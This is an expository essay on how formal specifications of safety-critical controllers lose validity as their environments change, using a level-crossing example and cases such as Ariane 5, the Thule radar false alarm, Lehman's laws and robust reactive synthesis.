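# Keeping formal specifications valid while the controlled system changes

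## What a formal specification promises and what it takes for granted

A formal specification defines, in a language with exact mathematical rules, what a system must do and under what assumptions about its surroundings. Engineers write formal specifications for controllers whose errors can kill people or black out cities, including the software that sets railway signals and keeps aircraft apart. They can then try to prove that a controller meets its specification. A proof covers every case the specification allows, not just the cases someone has tested.

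The proof stays correct as the railway changes, but the specification can stop fitting the railway. Signalling equipment, aircraft and power stations remain in service for decades, and the traffic, machinery and operating rules around them may no longer match what was specified when the system was adopted. To understand how this happens, we need to distinguish a specification's instructions to the controller from its claims about the world.

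Van Lamsweerde's *Formal Specification* defines a language as formal if it has rules for which sentences are well formed, what each sentence means, and how to infer one sentence from others. A specification written in English can be precise without being formal in this sense. The rules of inference make proof possible and let software do much of the checking.

### The machine and its environment

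Most of the vocabulary comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes the machine from the environment. The machine is the computer, programmed to do the job. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people will judge its effects. A requirement is a condition on the environment that people want to be true. For example, someone who calls a lift wants the car to come to their floor and does not care what is in the controller's memory.

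A machine interacts with its environment at only a few points. Jackson's lift controller can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. It cannot move the car directly or measure where the car is. It can still bring the car to a floor because the equipment has fixed properties. Each floor's sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and once the motor is off, the car rises another 8 inches and stops. So the controller switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor.

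In this account, a specification states only what must happen at the points of contact, such as switching the motor off when the sensor comes on. A programmer can implement that without knowing anything about lifts. The 8.25 inches and the 8 inches belong to a separate description, which engineers call domain knowledge, or assumptions when they want to stress that it might be wrong. Jackson distinguishes these descriptions by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications are optative, which means they express a wish, while domain knowledge is indicative, which means it expresses what people take to be fact.

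Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson tied the pieces together in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), with a formula that the field still uses:

K, S ⊢ R

K is the domain knowledge, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that one can prove the right side from the left side. In 2000, Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave published "A reference model for requirements and specifications", which Zave describes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* as a condensation of the same material.

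Jackson insists that R must follow from the domain knowledge, K, and the specification with no further knowledge of the environment, so K has to include every fact about the environment that the engineers rely on. If they leave one out because everybody knows it, they do not have a proof.

Zave and Jackson also listed the conditions under which the work on requirements is finished, and Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the list in full. Two of the conditions require proof, one that K and S together yield R and the other that K and S do not contradict each other. (Any requirement, however absurd, would follow from a contradiction, such as a K stating both that the lift always overruns by 8 inches and that it never does.) The condition on K itself is that somebody has "validated (checked informally)" each statement in it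 as true of the environment, so the proofs depend on people's informal judgment that the description is right.

It also has them do so before the machine is built. Chopra (2012) notes in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* that once the engineers have found a suitable K and S, the remaining work is largely the technical matter of implementing S. Following earlier work by Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather, Chopra adds that monitoring the requirements afterwards is still valuable because the domain assumptions may change.

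Engineers use "specification" to mean either S alone or, more broadly, S together with the assumptions it relies on. Van Lamsweerde's definition is broad enough to include assumptions about the environment. The broad sense is the right one for asking whether a specification is still valid, because S alone is an instruction and cannot be true or false.

### A level crossing

Suppose a road crosses a railway. A trackside detector sits 1,200 m before the crossing, and trains run at up to 40 m/s. The barriers take 12 s to close. The slowest road vehicle takes 15 s to clear the crossing after driving onto it. The requirement is that no vehicle is on the crossing when a train arrives.

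When the detector reports a train, the controller must command the barriers to close and keep them closed until a sensor at the crossing reports that the train has gone. The timing in the proof, measured in seconds, starts when the train passes the detector.

1. The train has 1,200 m to cover and never exceeds 40 m/s, so it cannot arrive before 1,200 / 40 = 30 s.
2. The detector reports the train at once and the controller sends its command at once, so the barriers have closed by 12 s.
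3. No vehicle enters after 12 s. One that entered at the last moment needs at most another 15 s, so the crossing is empty from 27 s onwards.
4. Since 27 is less than 30, the crossing has been empty for at least 3 s when the train arrives.

If d is the distance, v the highest train speed, b the closing time and c the clearing time, the argument works as long as d/v is greater than b + c. The margin is d/v − b − c, which is 3 s here. The example treats the controller's delay as zero, but a real controller would use up some of the 3 s.

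Four of the numbers are assumptions. The 30 s, 27 s and 3 s are calculated, so their accuracy depends on the figures used to calculate them. The proof also relies on non-numerical premises, which are easy to overlook.

| Assumption | Value | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from detector to crossing | 1,200 m | Where the engineers installed the detector |
| Highest train speed | 40 m/s | The line's speed limit, and drivers who keep to it |
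| Longest closing time | 12 s | Barrier motors in working order |
| Longest clearing time | 15 s | The vehicles that use this road |
| The sensors report every train correctly and at once | none | The sensors and their maintenance |
| No vehicle enters once the barriers have closed | none | The barriers, and the conduct of drivers |

These six lines make up the environment model, the mathematical description of the world on which the proof relies. The controller's guarantee is that, while all six hold, the crossing is empty at least 3 s before any train reaches it. This is slightly stronger than the requirement, so meeting the guarantee also meets the requirement. The proof shows only that the crossing is safe if all six lines are true. The instruction to the controller contains none of the four numbers, so it would be the same if they were different.

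Some of the lines are more reliable than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates domain properties, which hold because of natural law, from assumptions, which need not always hold. That a train covering 1,200 m at 40 m/s takes 30 s is a domain property. The speed limit is an assumption of the kind van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, which prescribes how some part of the world should behave but which the controller cannot enforce. The clearing time is a domain hypothesis, an assumption that describes the world and happens to be accurate. Van Lamsweerde notes that assumptions tend to be more volatile as the world evolves. In this example, trains could become faster or lorries longer.

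The meaning of the terms is an even weaker point. A proof uses a term such as "vehicle" without regard to what it stands for, so somebody has to decide whether a bicycle or a detached trailer counts. Van Lamsweerde points out that this link between formal terms and real things must be precise but can only be informal, since a formal definition would need further terms that also need defining. Jackson gives the example of an airline system that treats "flight" as a basic term, where somebody must decide whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight.

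### From a proof about a model to a fact about the world

The 1997 formula includes domain knowledge in the proof as a set of premises. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, instead place assumptions between the proof and the world. They write about cyber-physical systems, which are computers coupled to physical equipment. They distinguish a model m and offline artifacts x, such as the data from which engineers built or calibrated the model, from the real system w and the conditions e that it meets in operation. For the crossing, m is the set of inequalities above, x might be the roadside survey that produced the figure of 15 s, w is the actual barriers and track, and this afternoon's traffic is part of e.

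An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property of m and x only, and mathematics can settle it. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of w and e, and is what people care about. An assumption A is a condition on all four together. With ⊨ read as "satisfies", the relation is:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

A guarantee proved for the model carries over to the real system if the assumptions hold. If they do not, the crossing might still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

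The two accounts overlap a good deal in practice, but the newer one makes it clearer that an assumption is about a match between the system and the world. One example from Li and colleagues is "no distribution shift", the assumption that what a system observes in operation follows the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate its model. Whether this holds depends on that data as well as on the world. They also require that an assumption could be either true or false, so that someone could in principle test it.

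To see how often engineers write such things down, Li and colleagues examined 104 research papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control, and 25 on runtime assurance (checking and enforcing guarantees during operation). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand and labelled each by subject, sometimes with more than one label. They searched for phrases like "provided that" as well as the word "assume", and discarded statements too vague to be false, such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

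Of the labels on assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, meaning how the researchers had simplified the system or how faithful they took the model to be. External constraints, such as other agents and possible faults, made up 19.0%, physical matters such as timing and actuator limits 18.7%, and sensing and perception together 8.5%. Few assumptions concerned human behaviour or the properties of neural networks, even though learned components are common in these systems. Safety was the most frequent guarantee, at 27%. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting performance, even though missing an obstacle can obviously make a system unsafe.

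Anyone describing the level crossing would give the four numbers, and might well not think to add that the detector never misses a train. Li and colleagues cite a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay (2021) as one that states its sensing assumption explicitly, which is that no more than a set number of measurements may go missing in any run of a set length. The safety guarantee holds only within that limit.

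These percentages are uncertain because labelling by hand involves judgement. Li and colleagues concede that their broadest label, "system abstraction", may have absorbed assumptions that belonged elsewhere. It accounts for 35.5% of the total, so moving a quarter of it to sensing and perception would roughly double that category. They also note that page limits may explain some of the omissions. The survey is therefore much better evidence of what researchers publish than of what a railway or a grid operator keeps in its files.

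### Verification and validation

Verification checks a controller against its specification, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. Barry Boehm expressed the difference in 1984 as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. NASA's guidance for engineers describes verification as objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in its specification, and validation as a check that the system works as expected in its intended environment.

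At the crossing, verification means showing that the program sends the closing command whenever the detector reports a train. A proof tool can do this completely, and it can also check the arithmetic that leads from the six assumptions to the guarantee. Validation includes work that no proof tool can do, such as asking whether an empty crossing is all that people want (they may also object to waiting ten minutes for a slow goods train) and going out to the road with a stopwatch to see whether 15 s is enough.

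Van Lamsweerde gives an example of a car controller that would pass verification and still behave wrongly. The controller releases the handbrake when the engine speed rises. Its design assumes that engine speed rises exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses the accelerator exactly when he or she wants to set off. The desired behaviour follows logically from those assumptions. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so doing this in a parked car releases the handbrake. Van Lamsweerde's remedy is to suppose each assumption false and search for circumstances that would make it false, which in this case requires someone who knows enough about cars to think of the air conditioning.

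Validation is also specific to a place and time. NASA warns engineers who reuse a product in a new system not to rely on the verification and validation it passed in its original one. A controller that stays in place while the railway around it changes is in much the same position, but because nobody has moved it, there is no obvious occasion to validate it again.

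## What it means for a specification to become obsolete

A specification is obsolete if it was valid when engineers adopted it and has since ceased to be valid because something outside it changed. Validity has two parts: the assumptions must be true of the world, and the guarantee must be enough to secure what people require. Write w_t for the world at time t and R_t for what people require of it at that time. A specification with assumptions A and guarantee G is valid at t if

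w_t ⊨ A and G ⇒ R_t

A specification is obsolete at time t if it met this condition when it was adopted but no longer does because the world, or what people want from it, has changed. A and G have no subscript because nobody has edited them. A mistake that an engineer makes while editing the specification is an ordinary error rather than obsolescence.

A specification that was wrong from the start can lead to the same collision as one that became obsolete, and only the history of the road distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the surveyors who timed vehicles at the level crossing overlooked a farm whose tractor and trailer need 20 s to cross. The barriers take 12 s to close, so the crossing might not be empty until 32 s, and a train can arrive after 30 s. The specification was wrong from the start if the farmer already owned the trailer at the time of the survey, but it became obsolete if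 the farmer bought the trailer ten years later.

A specification becomes obsolete when whatever kept one of its assumptions true is gone, so a passing violation does not make it obsolete. Suppose that one evening a driver takes a train through at 45 m/s, against a limit of 40 m/s, and reaches the crossing in 26.7 s, slightly before the 27 s at which the crossing is sure to be empty. The speed assumption is false that evening but true again the next morning, because the limit is still in place and drivers still generally respect it. The boundary is not sharp. If half the drivers run at 45 m/s every evening, the limit no longer keeps speeds down, and it would be a mistake to keep treating each case as an exception.

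If the controller's computer crashes and never sends the closing command, the specification is still valid and the controller has failed to meet it. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, gives a way to separate such faults from other problems. Suppose a proof shows that the program makes a condition P true whenever the hardware works. The specification for the whole system can then be "either the hardware has failed or P". If the system meets this specification but P is false, the hardware has failed, and a hardware engineer rather than a programmer needs to fix it. Ladkin adds that no similar method protects against incorrect requirements.

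Wear is harder to classify, because the barrier motors belong to the controlled system and the proof relies on them. If a worn motor takes 16 s to close the barriers, the crossing is sure to be empty only after 31 s. The violation is temporary if the railway replaces the motor within the week, but the specification is obsolete if nobody makes the part any more and the railway accepts 16 s as the closing time.

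### Four kinds of obsolescence

In the simplest kind of obsolescence, an assumption becomes false. The railway buys faster trains and raises the speed limit to 50 m/s. The controller still behaves as before, but a train now arrives 24 s after passing the detector, and the crossing may not be clear until 27 s.

A smaller rise, to 44 m/s, would leave 27.3 s, a margin of 0.3 s. The specification would still be obsolete, because it assumes a maximum of 40 m/s, but an engineer could repair the proof by changing that number. A specification can therefore be obsolete while the crossing is still safe. The crossing becomes dangerous above about 44.4 m/s, which is 1,200 m divided by 27 s.

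A term can also stop referring to what it used to. Suppose the detector responds to weight on the rail, and the railway introduces a railcar too light to set it off. Passengers call the railcar a train, but the controller receives no report of it and leaves the barriers up, as its specification requires. Whether an assumption has become false depends on what "train" means. If it means what passengers mean, the assumption that the sensors report every train is now false. If it means whatever sets off the detector, as the programmers may have come to use the word, all six assumptions and the guarantee are still true. An inspector who reads the list this way will find no false assumptions, even though the guarantee no longer covers everything that can hit a lorry.

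*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) mentions a real case of this mismatch. Metal detectors under the road trigger some traffic lights, but bicycles contain too little iron to set them off. The specification would be wrong from the start if cyclists already used the junction when the lights were installed, but would become obsolete if only cars used it then and cyclists arrived later. Electricity grids have a similar problem with the word "frequency", because inverters (the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid) can misread the grid's frequency during a disturbance.

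New actors may appear that the environment model omits. Suppose the highway authority installs a traffic signal 40 m beyond the crossing, and at busy times the cars waiting for it queue back over the rails. The assumption that every vehicle clears the crossing within 15 s is then false, although measurements taken on a quiet morning would still support it. The model deals with vehicles one at a time and has no term for a queue or for the signal that causes it. Replacing 15 with a larger number would be a poor repair, because the clearing time now depends on the state of a signal that another authority controls.

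*Software Evolution* (Lehman and Ramil, 2003) explains why such omissions are unavoidable. The world has unlimited properties and a program deals with a limited number of them, so leaving a property out amounts to assuming that it does not matter. "There is no queue beyond the crossing" was one such assumption, and it was true, so nobody had any reason to write it down.

Finally, the requirement itself can change while the equipment and the traffic stay the same. After an accident elsewhere, a regulator might decide that a crossing must be empty for at least 10 s before a train arrives. All six assumptions still hold and the controller still guarantees 3 s, but that is no longer enough. Such changes are normal in automated factories. Beckert, Mund and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Evolutionary Changes*, note that engineers design many plants to run for several decades, during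 which the owners want to make new products or raise output. The engineers then have to revise the formal specification along with the code. Writing a specification is already a main reason industry hesitates to use formal methods, and Beckert and colleagues point out that these revisions add to the cost.

### Ariane 5: the software moved

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, an older rocket that was still in service.

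One part of that software aligned the unit before launch and computed nothing meaningful after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it still ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart the countdown after a stop in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons".

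The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion, but they protected only four, to limit the load on the computer. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

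On Ariane 4 the value stayed within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value became too large. The computer then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The back-up unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

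The assumption about horizontal velocity was true of Ariane 4 and stayed true, because that rocket did not change. Engineers reused the software on Ariane 5, where the assumption was false, so the specification was wrong for the new rocket from the start. It therefore did not become obsolete under the definition given above.

A looser definition of the term could include this case, because reusing the software changed its surroundings. As with the faster trains, the same program runs in both settings, but a number stays within its limit in only one of them. The two cases call for different precautions, though, because engineers who reuse software know when its surroundings will change and can check the assumptions before then.

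The Ariane 5 project partners agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for its inertial reference unit. The unit's tests followed the specification, so nobody ran it through a simulated Ariane 5 flight, which the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board says would have exposed the failure. The Board found no direct reference in the source code to the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected, and the volume of documents hid the decision from outside reviewers. It recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values the equipment supplies, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

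### The moon over Greenland

Smith opens with an older case, from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted it because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen.

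This specification was also wrong from the start, because the moon had not changed and the designers' model of what could return a radar signal had always been inadequate. The fault came to light soon after installation. If it had taken ten years, people would probably have said, wrongly, that the system had worked properly for ten years and then gone out of date. We cannot say whether a specification has become obsolete unless we know it was once valid, and a long run without incidents is only weak evidence of that.

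Smith uses the case to argue that a proof of correctness shows less than its name implies. It establishes what Smith calls "relative consistency", an agreement between program and specification. Smith says that no theory yet covers the fit between model and world. Smith sees no reason to believe that the builders of the warning system would have thought of the moon even if they had written a formal specification and proved the program correct. Smith ends the essay by warning that there will always be other situations that designers fail to anticipate.

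Ladkin, replying to Smith, accepts part of this, including that requirements are the weak point, but rejects the inference that because every model leaves things out, no proof can establish anything about the real world. A partial description can still be exactly true, as when someone says a jacket is red without mentioning its size. Some requirements are purely mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, and for these a proof can establish everything down to the hardware. Ladkin does not put the missile warning system in this class.

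Ladkin is right about partial descriptions, since the detector stands 1,200 m from the crossing whatever colour the trains are. But some omitted things affect the things in the model, as the queue affects the clearing time, and checking that the stated assumptions are true does not reveal which ones. In the mathematical example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 will always be 6, so a specification that covers only greatest common divisors can become obsolete only if people start to want something else.

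### Lehman's laws

Meir Lehman, who began studying how large programs change while working at IBM in the late 1960s, made a similar distinction. *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) describes an S-type program as one that people accept if, and only if, it satisfies a formal specification. An E-type program deals with a real-world problem or activity, and people judge it by its results there. Lehman's first law, from 1974, is that an E-type system becomes steadily less satisfactory unless somebody keeps adapting it.

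Lehman and Ramil recommend giving programmers S-type tasks, each with an exact specification, and building larger systems from the results. But they say that once such a component is in operation, it acquires E-type characteristics, and its specification will have to change along with its surroundings. By their account, this applies to a verified controller too, even though it might seem to be S-type.

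There are now eight laws, including continuing change. According to three others, a system grows more complex unless somebody works to prevent it, its functions must keep expanding to satisfy users, and its quality will appear to decline unless its maintainers account for changes in its surroundings. The remaining four describe the maintenance process. According to one of these, its average rate of activity tends to stay constant.

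A specification does not wear out physically. Laszlo Belady and Lehman observed in *A model of large program development* (1976) that software does not decay as hardware does. Maintaining a barrier motor means restoring it to its original condition, but that would not help a program that is unsatisfactory because its surroundings have changed.

Lehman and Ramil also set out the reasoning as a chain of definitions, observations and inferences, which in outline runs as follows.

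1. The real world has an unlimited number of properties, and they keep changing.
2. A program and its specification have a limited number, so they contain an unlimited number of assumptions about the rest.
3. Changes in the world may make some of those assumptions false.
4. Nobody can therefore guarantee that the program will remain satisfactory, and it must keep changing if it is to do so.

The step from 3 to 4 is weak. Because assumptions *may* become false, nobody can guarantee satisfaction, but the program *must* change only if an assumption that matters does become false while the program is in use. A crossing on a quiet branch line could keep the same trains, lorries and rules for forty years. Lehman and Ramil say that a formal derivation must wait for better definitions.

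Their evidence is also stronger for change in general than for obsolescence. They suggest that the assumptions behind software failures are more likely to have become invalid through outside changes than to have been invalid from the start. Yet none of their three examples involves an assumption that outside changes made invalid. The examples are Ariane 5; the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system, which failed in 1992 and whose designers had overlooked, when setting the requirements, that drivers could not work a complex interface while driving; and a particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that failed during commissioning.

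Lehman's laws were first based on data from a single product, IBM's OS/360 operating system, and critics objected to this and to the lack of precise definitions. Lehman and colleagues later examined other systems, including a banking system and a defence system. By 2001 Lehman and Ramil considered six of the eight laws broadly consistent with those data, including the law of continuing change. The law most closely related to obsolescence is that quality declines when maintainers ignore changes in a system's surroundings, and the data neither supported nor contradicted it. Counting changes also doesn't distinguish requested new features from repairs to assumptions that had become false.

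### Spacecraft after launch

Lutz and Mikulski come closer to separating them in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, a study of reports from seven spacecraft missions launched between 1989 and 1999, including Galileo and Cassini. Operators file such a report whenever a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly. Lutz and Mikulski examined what engineers had changed in response to the 189 most critical reports.

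In 145 cases the engineers changed something other than the software on board, such as operating procedures or software on the ground. The other 44 concerned the flight software. Fifteen of these led to changes in the code alone and nine to changes in the design. Another nine were a mixture, including five that Lutz and Mikulski could not yet classify. The remaining eleven led to new requirements, each of which added something the existing requirements had not covered rather than replacing an incorrect one.

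Seven of the eleven dealt with rare events. In one, debris drifted out and interfered with the spacecraft's ability to determine its position. In another, two redundant units failed and a message queue overflowed. These events had been possible since launch, but nobody had provided for them, so these cases are closer to the moonrise example than to the faster trains.

The other four made the software compensate for hardware. In one case, a damaged solar panel could not deploy as planned. In another, a component failed, and the engineers needed a way to switch it back on in case its two spares failed more severely. On the ground, a technician might have replaced the part, and the assumption that it worked would have been false for only a few days, but nobody can do that in space. The hardware had changed permanently, so software requirements that were correct at launch had become obsolete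 in the sense used here. The remaining two cases, unexpected rotation whenever a thruster fired and noise in some sensors close to an antenna, look more like properties the hardware had all along.

On this reading, about two of the eleven new requirements were responses to obsolescence and the rest to gaps that had existed from the beginning. This small share is evidence against any general claim that changes in the world cause most dangerous surprises. It is much weaker evidence against Lehman's first law, because Lutz and Mikulski deliberately left out planned changes, where continuing adaptation would mostly appear. Mission teams make many such changes, often sending up new software before a manoeuvre or a new phase of observation.

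Spacecraft also have unusually stable surroundings. Other operators do not add faster vehicles or new junctions to their routes, and most of these missions had been flying for only a few years. Power grids, airspace and railways stay in service much longer and share their surroundings with many other parties, so obsolescence probably accounts for more of their problems, though the spacecraft data cannot show how much more.

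Each of Lutz and Mikulski's cases began with an operator who noticed something odd. At the crossing with 50 m/s trains, though, most drivers would be well clear of the rails before the train came, so on an ordinary day nobody would see anything to report.

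## Why a proof gives no warning when its assumptions fail

If an engineer rechecks the crossing's proof with a proof tool a year after the 50 m/s trains arrive, the tool still accepts it, even though one of the six assumptions is now false.

A proof gives no warning when its assumptions fail because of what "if" means in logic. The statement "if A then G", written A → G, is false only when A is true and G is false, so whenever A is false, the statement is true whether or not G is. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) shows this in a table of scores, where 1 means that an outcome meets the specification and 0 that it does not.

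| | Assumptions false | Assumptions true |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee fails | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantee holds | 1 | 1 |

If a 50 m/s train hits a lorry on the crossing, the outcome belongs in the top left cell, so the system has met its specification.

### Vacuous satisfaction

A system satisfies a specification vacuously if it does so only because the "if" part never comes true. Suppose the railway replaces its whole fleet with the light railcars that do not set off the detector. The specification requires the controller to close the barriers whenever the detector reports a train. The detector never reports one, so the controller satisfies the specification while the barriers stay up, and it would do so even if it were not connected to the barriers.

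*Vacuity in Testing*, by Ball and Kupferman, gives a more exact definition, which Ilan Beer and colleagues proposed in 2001. Part of a specification has no effect if the system would still satisfy the specification with that part replaced by anything else. A system satisfies a specification vacuously if the specification has such a part. In the railcar example, "close the barriers" has no effect because the controller would also satisfy a requirement to open the barriers whenever the detector reports a train.

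Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. Checking for vacuous passes has since become standard in commercial model checkers (tools that search a model exhaustively for violations), according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

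*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar check for machine-written mathematical proofs. The checker replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries the proof again. If the proof still works, the theorem's hypotheses probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. A theorem about Fresnel integrals prompted the check. Its formal version had looked faithful to the original, but its hypotheses could not all be true.

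These checks would not help the railway, because they compare a specification with a model. In the crossing's model, trains still run at up to 40 m/s and the detector still reports them, so the "if" part is satisfied and the checker finds nothing wrong. The checker would find a contradiction if someone added a 50 m/s train to the premises, but only someone who already knew that the speed assumption was false would know to add one.

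### Why the railway may not notice either

Logic explains only why the proof tool gives no warning. Drivers, inspectors or accident records might still reveal the change. The argument that they tend not to reveal it has four premises, each open to objection.

One reason is that a proof is about a model. The tool reads the figure of 40 m/s from a file, which is never updated with measurements from the track. Other engineering calculations have the same weakness, and a formal proof at least lists its premises, so an inspector can check them on site. That is an advantage over calculation on paper, but less of one over testing, because a trial run on the real line would involve the new trains even if nobody had updated the file. A railway that gives up such trials because it has a proof loses one of its chances to notice that an assumption no longer holds.

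The argument also assumes that many assumptions are unwritten. This is possible even in a formal proof, which must state the figures it uses but not the reasons why they are true. Without the 12 s closing time, the proof stops at its second step. But the 15 s clearing time covers everything that happens to a vehicle between entering the crossing and leaving it, so the proof goes through without any mention of queues.

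The way people write assumptions makes such gaps more likely. Bloem and colleagues observe that engineers typically add assumptions only as needed. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a controller possible, rather than to describe its surroundings accurately.

Safety margins also absorb change until it has used them up. If the railway raises its speed limit from 40 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, the crossing's margin falls from 3.0 s to 2.3, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.3 s, and at 45 m/s it is −0.3 s. Nothing visible happens at any of these steps. An engineer could see the margin shrinking years in advance, but would have to recalculate the worst case from current figures, because a log of what happens at the crossing is a poor measure of the margin. A car that needs 4 s to cross is clear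 by 16 s at the latest, which is 14 s before a 40 m/s train and more than 10 s before a 45 m/s train. The log would therefore still show plenty of time to spare after the guaranteed margin had gone.

The last premise is that protective functions encounter the conditions they are designed for only in rare emergencies. This holds for the crossing even though the barriers close for every train, because the 3 s margin matters only when one of the slowest vehicles drives on at the last moment in front of one of the fastest trains. Suppose that one train in ten runs at top speed and that one closure in 2,000 happens just as such a vehicle drives on. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 20,000 trains, or about once in 500 days on a line with forty trains a day.

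Ball and Kupferman describe the same problem in software testing. A set of tests passes a specification vacuously if it would also pass a stricter one. An ordinary year of operation at the crossing might meet a 10 s clearance requirement as well as the 3 s one, and it would then have hardly tested the 3 s requirement.

Operators can instead stage the emergency by closing the line and timing a slow lorry over the rails, which works if they know which lorries are now the slowest. Some functions need no staging because they run all the time with little margin. If the car in Jackson's lift began to overrun by 10 inches instead of 8, passengers would find a step at every floor.

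The argument suggests that failed assumptions tend to go unnoticed, especially in protective systems with generous margins. The strength of this tendency is hard to measure, because people record such failures only after an accident or a deliberate check reveals them.

### Specifications that degrade gradually

When the trains speed up, the crossing's controller at least keeps closing the barriers, but a controller built by reactive synthesis might not. In reactive synthesis, a program takes a specification of the form A → G and builds a controller that satisfies it. The program may build any controller that scores 1 in the table above.

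Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a synthesised controller may stop serving any of them, even though it could have handled most of them or answered a little more slowly. *Specification-Centered Robustness*, by Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, reports that synthesis tools have produced several controllers with a "sulk state", which the controller enters at the first violation of an assumption and never leaves. The paper points out that synthesis tools lack a human designer's sense of what behaviour is natural.

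One remedy is to make the specification count errors. This is the approach of Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, a paper from 2009. An environment error is a violation of an assumption, and a system error is a violation of a guarantee. A controller is robust if a finite number of environment errors can lead to only a finite number of system errors. It is k-robust if, at every point in every run,

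system errors ≤ k × environment errors + a

where a is a constant. A smaller k means that the controller copes better.

In their example, a controller shares a resource between two clients. It must grant each request in the next step and never give both clients access at once. The specification assumes that the clients never make requests at the same time. Three controllers satisfy it. One can ignore a client forever after a single simultaneous request, so it is not robust. Another grants neither client access while simultaneous requests continue, which causes two system errors for each violation of the assumption, so it is 2-robust. The third serves one of the two clients and is 1-robust.

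This suits a passing disturbance better than a permanent change. If an assumption stays false, environment errors can continue without limit, and plain robustness then requires nothing of the controller. A bound on the ratio still applies, but it may guarantee little. In the crossing example, suppose each train above 40 m/s counts as an environment error and each train that reaches the crossing while it is occupied counts as a system error. If the other five assumptions hold, only a train above 40 m/s can reach an occupied crossing. The existing controller is therefore already 1-robust, even though this permits one collision for every fast train.

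Counting errors also fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen, because no finite record can show that it never will. In *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues instead count how many guarantees still hold when a given number of assumptions fail. In their example, five philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs two chopsticks to eat, and the assumption is that everyone who eats eventually gets full. If one philosopher never gets full, a scheduler that feeds one person at a time starves the other four. A scheduler that feeds fixed pairs and waits for both to finish starves three. A scheduler that gives each eater's turn to someone else as soon as it ends starves only the two neighbours of the philosopher who never gets full.

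This measure does cover permanent change, because the surviving guarantees hold no matter how long the assumption stays false. It helps most when a system has many guarantees and can do without some of them, whereas the crossing has only one.

Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu (2014) dealt with intermittent violations. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, the method builds a controller that keeps all its guarantees if at most k violations occur between quiet periods and each quiet period is long enough for the controller to recover. When tolerating violations of one assumption makes it impossible to tolerate violations of another, the method gives the engineer all the best compromises. It addresses violations such as an occasional 45 m/s train. Once the railway has raised the limit, fast trains may leave no quiet period long enough for recovery, in which case the guarantees no longer hold.

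### How much change a design tolerates

Engineers can also calculate how far a finished design's environment may depart from the model before the design becomes unsafe. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) describe the environment by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a list of the transitions between states that each action can cause. A deviation is a set of extra transitions. They consider only additions, because removing transitions cannot make a safe system unsafe.

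Their algorithm first adds every possible transition, then works out which added transitions to remove so that no sequence of events can violate the safety property. The added transitions that remain form a tolerable deviation, and the algorithm keeps the deviations that are as large as possible. There may be several, because removing different transitions can prevent the same violation. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the model.

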